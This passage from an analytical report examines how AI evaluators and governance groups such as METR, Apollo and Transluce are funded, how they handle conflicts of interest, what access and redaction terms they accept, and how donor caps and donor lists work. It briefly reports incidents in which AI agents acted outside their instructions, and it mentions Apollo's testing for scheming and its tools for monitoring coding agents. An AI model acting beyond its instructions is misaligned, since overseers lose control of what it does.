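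The new rule is stricter than those of Encode and AVERI, whose bans on employees' gifts apply only to executives. Its phrase "at the direction of" also covers an employee who asks a donor-advised fund to send the money. The rule does not mention former employees, who may keep their shares, or outside investors such as Jaan Tallinn, and METR still lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

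METR also has a separate conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, in which METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on those grounds. A ban on donations can't do much about social ties, and some would remain even if METR moved offices, because it hires from the same small field as the companies.

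### Apollo Research charges for its work

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers). It started on philanthropic money, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*, but this did not give it much security. According to Apollo's *18 Month Update* (2024), it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

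Apollo now thinks that the companies should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should model themselves on larger, established industries and receive fair compensation. Apollo generally asks for the market rate, at least until the field develops better mechanisms, and it applies four rules:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
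- It refuses other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation, so that person takes no part in the evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The second rule prevents a company from paying an ordinary fee for an evaluation and then rewarding Apollo with a large research grant. The third rule covers shareholdings directly, which none of the published think tank policies did. Apollo does not say who decides what counts as a financial interest, or whether it reports recusals to readers.

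The companies accept the ban on pay for results too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash or credits, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the findings. But a company can still reward a friendly evaluator by hiring it again. Apollo's rules cover the fee for the current job but not the prospect of another contract. An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so Apollo will never have many clients for this work.

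Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. Apollo raised its first funding round, led by the investment firm 50Y, to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still partly supports its governance work and some of its research.

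Selling products adds a conflict that Apollo's 2025 rules do not clearly cover, because a software license is neither a grant nor an investment. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those could be companies whose models it evaluates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research, which helps, but the same shareholders benefit from both.

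Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold the seat. He can raise objections that an ordinary director might not, but the other two directors could presumably outvote him. Apollo plans to add a second mission seat when the board grows to six.

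It is hard to say which model is better. METR's avoids the simplest way for a company to reward an evaluator and is easier for outsiders to check. Apollo's is probably easier to scale and, like FAR.AI's consulting fees, avoids subsidizing the companies with donors' money. But under both models, the company still controls the evaluator's access.

### What METR concedes for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how that control affects an evaluator that takes no cash. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

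The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. Excerpts that OpenAI published from its contracts in November 2025 give a sense of the older terms. Assessors had to get written approval before publishing, and results from unreleased models were confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so assessors couldn't freely tell readers what they had signed.

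METR still made several concessions. Any company could leave the pilot silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left before the other four finished. Silent exits also weakened METR's best source of leverage, which is that a company would look bad for walking out on a well-known evaluator. METR allowed them because companies might otherwise not have joined a process that nobody had tried before.

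Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful author might drop such a claim anyway, but METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships. This suggests that it would have been a little less cautious about a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

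One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring of 2026. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that a company changed any of them. But METR describes influence on tone, detail and comparison between companies, which a ban on company money would not prevent. Comparison would have been most useful to a policymaker who wanted to know which of the four companies was most careless.

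### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies' need for outside evaluation grew later that year, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies ignored their findings.

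Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on October 15. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic does not pay METR for this. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

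The written terms give METR fairly strong rights to publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto a report and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained.

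A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off (waiting) periods for people who move between an evaluator and a company.

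The agreements differ more than their shared label suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an agreement's terms. The terms of Apollo's agreement come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
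|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow preset categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
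| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | The redactions, and whether they were justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Payment | None | Apollo generally charges market rates | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

Transluce will get to test at least one internal-only model but won't be able to publish what it finds there. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see the results. OpenAI also vets individual Transluce staff. It has good reasons to check for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could also use the vetting to keep out a known critic.

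Under an unusual restriction, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from careless remarks by junior staff, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing an accurate remark that embarrasses the company.

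Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an independent assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an AI company can offer an evaluator much more than a fee, and a possible takeover doesn't show up in any list of donors.

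### How the embedded arrangements have worked so far

METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on November 5, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project between August 12 and October 29 and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

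METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

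That explanation is believable, because competitors would want evidence of how a company speeds up its research. But readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. That is reasonable to ask when an evaluator has a good reputation, but its independence matters more when nobody else can check the work. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from this report, while the terms it had announced three weeks earlier limited redactions to a few preset categories. The difference may be because the work had begun in August.

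OpenAI's program drew more criticism before it had produced anything. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would presumably discourage an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

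Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluator's office and laptop, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't end their visit. Gyges puts most weight on this difference, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Still, withdrawing access would hurt a company that promised it in public shortly before selling shares to investors. That gives METR more leverage than it had in the spring, though no one knows how much of it will last after public attention moves on.

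Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion, except for the tokens it receives from Anthropic. But a team that uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and tools depends on the company operationally about as much as an outsider can.

### What the auditing proposals ask for

Evaluators have started to write down the conditions they want. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR's *Careers* page says METR contributed to it. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare what each company allowed. The standard has no legal force, so an evaluator offered worse terms can only disclose them or decline the work.

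*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information. To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and the industry would observe cooling-off periods in both directions. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

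Standard contract terms for all auditors could make a real difference to METR's and Apollo's problem. At present each evaluator negotiates its own contract, so one that insists on the right to publish can lose the work to one that doesn't. If all auditors worked on the same terms, a company would gain nothing by switching. This only works if the terms are compulsory, or if enough good evaluators refuse anything less.

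Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says. They put the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would make auditors accountable to someone other than the company.

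Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI helped write the paper, and all four organizations could gain from a bigger market for audits. Its proposed rules would also restrict these organizations, so the conflict of interest hasn't obviously made the proposals softer. The paper mostly leaves the question of payment open, but it calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

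### A common fund that chooses the evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Brundage has suggested a similar common pool. The Health Effects Institute, an older institution built on a similar idea, studies air pollution with money from both carmakers and the US government.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the top companies were each spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The two compare this amount to the audit fees of S&P 500 companies. Usefully, contributions would grow with the industry. But the formula would need to account for developers that rent their computing power, since they could owe very little on a strict reading.

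An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide which organizations qualify as evaluators. Evaluators that work with a single company would rotate after a set period. They could also report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund would fix the main weakness of Apollo's model because companies would no longer choose their evaluators, so they couldn't switch to another one if they disliked a report. Evaluators would also have much less fundraising to do. Apollo's policy seems compatible with the idea, since it treats market-rate fees as temporary. METR might have more trouble with it, because the pooled money would still come from AI companies. Unless the fund persuaded METR to relax its rule, it would have to do without the best-known evaluator in the field.

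The companies as a group would keep some influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, members can reduce them when they dislike the reports. But depending on a whole industry is better than depending on one client, because rivals are unlikely to all dislike the same report.

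Rotation has drawbacks too. METR and Apollo have spent years learning how particular companies work, and a new team would have to start again. With so few qualified evaluators, the same organizations might also just swap companies every few years.

Access is the harder problem, because paying for an evaluation does not guarantee it. If the fund assigned Apollo to evaluate OpenAI and paid for the work, OpenAI would still decide which models, records and employees Apollo saw. Koivula and Tlaie require that evaluators get sufficient access, but a voluntary fund could punish a member that refused only by publicizing the refusal. A law could make both the payments and the access compulsory. The Illinois audit requirement is only a partial solution, since developers will still commission the audits themselves.

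## What does a cap on one donor's share achieve?

A donor cap limits the share of an organization's income that may come from one donor or one kind of donor. It suits organizations that are willing to accept money from a source but don't want to depend on it. Any donor can stop giving, which is a much greater threat to an organization that would have to lay off half its staff than to one that would have to cancel a conference. An organization that could survive the loss can more easily publish something the donor will hate.

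Rules for financial auditors are based on the same reasoning. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), part of the international ethics code for accountants, warns that a firm with one very large client has a financial interest in pleasing that client and may feel intimidated by it.

### What losing a donor does to a budget

A hypothetical research institute has an annual budget of $10 million. Donor A gives 45% of it, donor B gives 25%, and ten smaller donors give 3% each. The institute has 40 staff and $5 million in reserves, enough to run for six months without income. The table shows what happens if one donor leaves and nobody replaces the money. The last column assumes that the institute doesn't use its reserves and cuts all spending in proportion.

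| Donor lost | Income lost per year | How long reserves could fill the gap | Jobs lost if it cuts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (45%) | $4.5m | 13 months | 18 |
| B (25%) | $2.5m | 2 years | 10 |
| For comparison, a donor at 20% | $2m | 2.5 years | 8 |
| One small donor (3%) | $0.3m | Over 16 years | About 1 |

Reserves provide some of the same protection as a cap. Thirteen months is a reasonable amount of time to look for new donors. Without reserves, the institute would lose nearly half its staff soon after A's last payment. GiveWell (2011), a nonprofit that recommends global health charities, aims to have 12 months of reserves at any point in the coming year. If the imaginary institute held a full year's budget in reserve, it could replace A's money for more than two years.

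Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the squares. For the institute, this gives 0.45² + 0.25² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.274. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of donors of about 3.6. So the institute's income is about as concentrated as if it came from between three and four equal donors, although its website would list twelve.

Squaring gives the large donors most of the weight. A alone accounts for about three-quarters of the 0.274, and the ten small donors together for about 3%. Recruiting another small donor would barely change the result. This is right, because it would also barely change what happens if A leaves. But the formula counts each named donor separately, even when their money has the same source. If A and B both pass on the same family's money, their combined share is 70%, the sum rises to 0.499 and the effective number of donors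 falls to two.

### The few caps in the field

Very few AI governance organizations have caps, and FAR.AI appears to be the only group focused on AI that currently publishes a numerical one. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's revenue from all for-profit AI developers combined may not exceed 10% of its total annual revenue. The limit includes charities acting on developers' behalf, so a company can't avoid it by paying through its own foundation. If every AI company stopped paying FAR.AI at once, it would lose at most a tenth of its income.

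The cap is part of FAR.AI's consulting policy, which also covers what clients can ask for. Leadership must approve every engagement. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example while a developer fixes a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitors. It signs non-disclosure agreements, which often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it won't sign one that limits what it can say about publicly available models. These rules matter at least as much as the 10% cap, since a client that pays 2% of the budget could still block publication of a report if its contract allowed that.

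FAR.AI also promises to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for AI developers, but the page with the promise doesn't give the fraction. The disclosure also wouldn't include gifts from developers, which the cap seems to cover. It is unclear which charities act "on behalf of" developers. For example, FAR.AI's money from the fund that the Frontier Model Forum supports would count toward the 10% only on a strict reading.

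Two other organizations have come close to a cap. Brundage wrote at AVERI's launch in January 2026 that no donor provided a majority of its funding, but that statement doesn't commit AVERI to keeping it that way. METR once limited gifts from AI company employees to less than half its funding and now refuses such gifts.

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, reports in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The paper sets no limit of its own. No major AI safety grantmaker appears to publish a limit on its share of a grantee's budget.

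### Caps in neighboring fields

Caps are easier to find among digital rights groups and European think tanks, where they mostly apply to companies. EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group, both have one. interface's *Financial Transparency* describes a cap at a Berlin think tank that studies technology policy, including AI, and Bruegel's *Transparency* gives a similar figure for an economics think tank in Brussels. Outside these groups, Accountability Counsel's *Gift and Revenue Acceptance Policy* (2020) limits money from both governments and companies. GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* describes the broadest rule, which covers any person or entity.

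| Organization | Limit on one donor | Limit on a kind of donor |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | None | 10% from for-profit AI developers |
| EDRi | 7.5% of the previous year's income for a single company donation | 30% from companies |
| Bits of Freedom | 2.5% per company | One-third from companies, stated as an ambition |
| interface | 5% per company | None |
| Bruegel | 5% per member, stated as a description | None with a figure |
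| Accountability Counsel | None | 20% from companies and 20% from governments |
| GiveWell | 20% of operating expenses | None |

A cap on corporate donations does little to prevent dependence on a donor if most of the money comes from foundations. In 2024, interface reported €25,000 in corporate donations, about 1% of its income. The Hewlett Foundation and a consortium associated with it gave €606,000, between a fifth and a third of the total. The share is uncertain because the grants that interface lists add up to more than the income it states. The 5% limit would have mattered only if one company had offered several times what all companies gave together. In practice, interface gets more protection from another rule on the same page, under which it generally refuses money from companies that its work directly affects.

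As an alternative to a cap for companies, Bruegel charges every corporate member the same €50,000 a year. No company can gain influence by paying more than the others, and losing any one of them costs Bruegel the same modest amount.

EDRi's board can approve donations above its limits case by case. This is sensible if a gift is slightly over the limit, but the board would be deciding with the money already on offer, which would make it harder to be objective.

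GiveWell passes money above its cap on to health programs, so it doesn't have to refuse it. Between 2018 and 2023, it moved more than $140 million out of its unrestricted funds under the cap and its reserves policy combined, over twice what it spent on its own operations. Few think tanks could copy this, because while GiveWell's donors presumably don't mind if their money ends up buying malaria nets, a donor who wanted a report on AI legislation might mind a lot.

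GiveWell has also loosened its cap when it became inconvenient. In 2013, GiveWell decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. The Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell, later grew to about half of operating expenses. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) announced that the board would keep the 20% limit for its work on top charities but allow 50% for the project. If each half of the budget reached its limit, Good Ventures could supply about 35% of the whole. The change was public and fairly reasonable, since Good Ventures was the project's partner and it would have been odd to make other donors pay for most of it. The project later became Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder.

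### Why a strict cap can be worse than losing the donor

Suppose the imaginary institute adopts a 20% cap, which both A and B exceed. If ten more donors each offer $300,000, the institute can take $2 million from A, $2 million from B and $6 million from everyone else. Its effective number of donors rises from 3.6 to about ten without any layoffs.

If no new donors appear, the institute has to turn money away. Each refusal shrinks the budget and lowers the 20% limit, so the institute has to refuse more, until the budget reaches $5 million, with $1 million each from A and B and $3 million from the small donors. If A had withdrawn instead, the institute would have had $5.5 million, so the cap would have cost it more than the loss it was meant to guard against.

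This is probably a large part of why caps are so rare, especially in a field where one funder supplied roughly 70% of last year's money. A cap works much better as a target with a deadline than as a rule that takes effect immediately. For example, the board could promise to reduce A's share to below 30% within four years and publish the actual share each year. The board could meet such a target more easily than an immediate cap, but it could also postpone the deadline more easily.

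Caps also give the other donors more leverage. Coefficient Giving describes an "implicit match", in which a dollar from someone else unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures, because the grantee can then accept more without exceeding its target. It has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for the same reason. Caps magnify losses in the same way. If an organization limits its main donor to half its income and loses $1 million from the others, it has to give up $1 million from the main donor too. A small donor who threatens to leave therefore puts twice their own contribution at risk. This may be an acceptable tradeoff, since several moderately powerful donors are usually easier to resist than one very powerful donor.

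### What the percentage misses

A cap on a donor's share of annual income works poorly for multi-year grants. Suppose A pays $13.5 million up front for three years instead of $4.5 million a year. A's share of income is then 71% in the first year and zero in the next two. The cap would flag the first year, when the institute already has the money and can say what it likes, but not the third, when everyone there is worrying about whether A will renew.

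Pass-through funders cause a different problem, because the funder named on a payment may not be the one who decided to make it. CFG, for example, thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a pooled fund for AI safety, and a donor-advised fund account for supporting particular programs. This isn't improper, and a pooled fund may have many donors. But readers can't calculate any donor's share from these names or tell when two of them stand for the same donor. A cap would have to apply to the original source of the money, as FAR.AI's is meant to do for companies.

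Percentage caps usually don't cover in-kind support either. To count free model access toward a cap, an evaluator would need to price it. The list price might overstate its value, because an organization wouldn't necessarily buy as many credits as it accepts for free.

New organizations often have one founding donor, as CSET did, so a cap that applied from the start could prevent them from opening. It could reasonably begin after a few years. Even at an established organization, a cap counts only money already received. A foundation that gives 3% of the budget now and might give 30% next year can have more influence than its current share suggests, because staff hope to win the larger grant and don't want to lose the current one.

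A cap also doesn't affect which organizations donors choose to fund. An institute could get 5% of its funding from each of twenty donors who all chose it because of the same opinion.

### The 15% limit for auditors

The IESBA code for accountants sets a binding limit that works differently from the caps above. It applies when a "public interest entity", such as a listed company, accounts for more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row. The firm must then consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion, and must arrange the review if that would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. The client or the firm must also disclose the dependence publicly. If the dependence lasts five years, the firm must stop auditing that client.

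The firm can stay on longer if there is a compelling public interest reason, such as a lack of other firms able to do the audit. A regulator or professional body has to agree, and an outside accountant must review the work every year. For clients that are not public interest entities, the limit is 30% over five years, and exceeding it may lead to an outside review but does not force the firm to leave. National bodies have also adopted the stricter threshold. ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* describes the explicit 15% limit in the English accountancy body's revised code.

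Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014 also uses a 15% threshold, but measures it over three consecutive years. An auditor whose fees from a client exceed it must tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threats to its independence. The committee then considers whether a second auditor should check the work. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue, for two more years at most. This relies heavily on the client, whose own committee judges whether the auditor is too dependent on it. The two-year maximum limits the harm from a poor decision, and member states can set stricter rules.

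Both systems treat 15% as a trigger for more scrutiny and require a separation only later. An AI governance organization could copy this without halving its budget. If a donor's share exceeded a threshold for two years, the organization could ask an outside reviewer to check its work on subjects where that donor has a stake, and disclose the review publicly.

The 15% figure itself transfers less well to AI governance. An auditor's largest payer is also a company it judges. The same is true of an AI evaluator that charges for tests, but not of a think tank funded by a foundation. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to keep each under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier AI companies willing to pay. Such evaluators would probably have to rely on the exception for a lack of alternatives from the start.

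### The US public support test

American charities already face a limit on concentrated funding, though Congress created it for tax purposes. A charity that relies on donations normally has to show that at least one-third of its support over five years came from the public. Under the Internal Revenue Code and its regulations, money from any one donor counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The rules add together gifts from a donor, close relatives and businesses they control. Most voluntary caps don't mention combining gifts this way.

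If the imaginary institute's funding stays the same for five years, each of its twelve donors counts for 2%, so its public support is 24% and it fails the one-third test. It can still qualify with as little as 10% if other facts, including a continuing effort to attract money from the public or government, show that it is publicly supported. A charity that fails both tests for two years in a row generally becomes a private foundation. It then pays tax on its investment income and follows stricter operating rules, and its donors get less generous tax deductions.

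Despite its 2% figure, the test allows a charity to depend heavily on one donor. If every other donor gives 2% or less of the charity's total support, one donor can supply about 68%, because the small gifts alone nearly reach the required one-third. Under the 10% version of the test, one donor can supply 92%.

The test also has several exceptions. Money from governments and other publicly supported charities generally counts in full, unless a donor earmarked it for the recipient. Sponsors of donor-advised funds are usually public charities, so if A sent its 45% through one, the institute's public support would generally rise from 24% to 67%, even though the money came from the same donor. A charity can leave out an unusually large and unexpected gift that meets certain conditions. New charities that can reasonably expect to pass get five years before their actual support decides their status.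 Universities don't have to take the test, so CSET's dependence on Open Philanthropy posed no problem for Georgetown's status.

The test is therefore a poor guide to whether a donor could influence a think tank. But it has one advantage over every voluntary cap in the field, because charities must report the calculation on a public tax form. The form shows how much of their support exceeded the 2% limit, but not who gave it.

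## What can a public donor list tell a reader?

A charity's public tax form shows how concentrated its support is, but not who gave it. US law doesn't require most charities to publish a list of donors, so readers who want names mostly depend on what the organization chooses to release. AI governance organizations differ widely in how much they reveal, and the table compares four of them. The entry for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, comes from its *Transparency and Financials*.

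| Organization | Donors it lists | Amounts | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A selection, with no stated minimum | None | None | None |
| MIRI | Those who have given at least $500,000 since 2000 | Minimum only | Years, for anonymous donors | None |
| CSET | Those who gave at least $2,500 | Bands, with no upper limit above $10 million | None | None |
| Epoch AI | Those who gave at least $70,000 | Exact | Month | For some gifts |

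The detail readers need depends on what they want to check. To check whether an organization follows its ban on company money, they need every donor's name but no amounts. To check a limit on each donor's share of income, they need the amounts and the organization's total income. Grant dates help them work out when a large grant will run out, which is when the donor probably has the most influence. The purpose of each grant shows which questions the donor wanted answered.

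Nobody outside METR can confirm from its donor list that it has followed its own rule on gifts. METR refuses gifts from anyone who works at a frontier AI company, but it describes some donors only as individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm, and mentions "many others" without naming them all. METR has probably followed the rule, since a breach would be very embarrassing and the donor could reveal it at any time.

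The list also includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. An AI company employee could give to one of these funds, and its managers could then grant the money to METR. That probably wouldn't break METR's ban on gifts made "at the direction of" employees, and the employee would have little influence over METR.

The top donor on MIRI's list, ahead of Open Philanthropy, is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021. A different anonymous Ethereum investor gave in 2026. Readers can learn roughly how these donors made their money and when they gave it, but not whether either one owns shares in an AI company. For smaller donors, an older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* pointed to a list of people who had given $5,000 or more and wanted acknowledgment, so someone missing from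 that list may still have donated.

### What CSET's bands can hide

CSET's donor list places Open Philanthropy alone in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more, and 29 other donors in lower bands. Based on the limits of their bands, those 29 donors gave between $7.9 million and $66 million combined. Going by the list alone, Open Philanthropy could have given anywhere from 13% of the total from all 30 donors to nearly all of it.

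Grant records narrow the estimate of Open Philanthropy's share a lot. The $97 million it had given CSET by 2021 would be between about 59% and 93% of the total. This assumes that CSET's donor list covers all gifts since CSET opened in 2019, which CSET doesn't state. Any later grants from Open Philanthropy would raise the share. CSET's list therefore identifies the largest donor, but readers need another source to estimate that donor's share.

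CSET lists two donors as anonymous. According to their donation bands, they gave at most about $215,000 combined, so a reader can ignore them when working out who mainly funds CSET, but not when checking whether a particular company donated.

Company money can be hard to add up from CSET's donor list. Google has two entries, Google.org and Google Research. CSET also received between $200,000 and $499,999 from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which a reader would count as company money only if they knew that the Forum is the AI companies' own association.

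### Tracing a GovAI grant

GovAI names Coefficient Giving among its funders for 2025. A reader can follow that name back to the original source of the money:

1. The reader has to search under both Coefficient Giving and its former name, Open Philanthropy.
2. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million to GovAI, which Open Philanthropy recommended.
3. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the money comes from the fortune that Moskovitz made at Facebook.

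The $2.8 million grant equals nearly a quarter of what GovAI spent in 2025. Good Ventures gives no period for the grant, so the share for that year would be lower if the grant covers more than one year. The share could also be higher, because the same record mentions other support from Open Philanthropy a month earlier.

This funding is unusually easy to trace because the foundation publishes its grants and the donors are famous. Readers can also check US tax filings, since a private foundation must list every grant it pays and name its large donors in a public return. But a foundation that uses the calendar year can file as late as November of the following year, so a grant paid in January 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

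In an older grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI "via the Centre for Effective Altruism", another charity. Someone who searched tax filings for GovAI's name could easily miss this grant, because the money went to the Centre first. It is easy to find in Open Philanthropy's own record, which names both organizations.

### Where the trail stops

American charities report their large donors to the tax authorities, but most can remove names and addresses from the public copy of the filing, which normally still shows the amounts. A reader can sometimes identify a donor by matching an amount to an entry in a grantmaker's database, but this doesn't work if the money came from a private individual who publishes nothing.

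Fiscal sponsors make the search longer. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations for projects without charitable status. Before 2024, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was the fiscal sponsor for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* covers only donations since the program became a separate organization and refers readers to BERI for the rest. BERI doesn't always give the legal donor's full corporate name, because it cares more about showing what kind of supporters it has than about technical accuracy. That probably suits most readers, but it makes the entries harder to match with tax filings.

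Readers often can't trace a donation past a donor-advised fund. A donor gives money to the fund's sponsor, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor then reports the grant as its own. Horizon's $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 could have come from one donor or many, and the tax filings don't show which. Horizon may well know who the donors were, and it could publish their names if they agreed.

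Pooled funds also hide donors, but this matters less if the fund's managers choose the recipients. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a collaborative funding initiative, as part of a $38 million project with the research organization RAND. The initiative's name doesn't identify whose money METR received. Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to trace because Jaan Tallinn is publicly known to be its main long-term funder.

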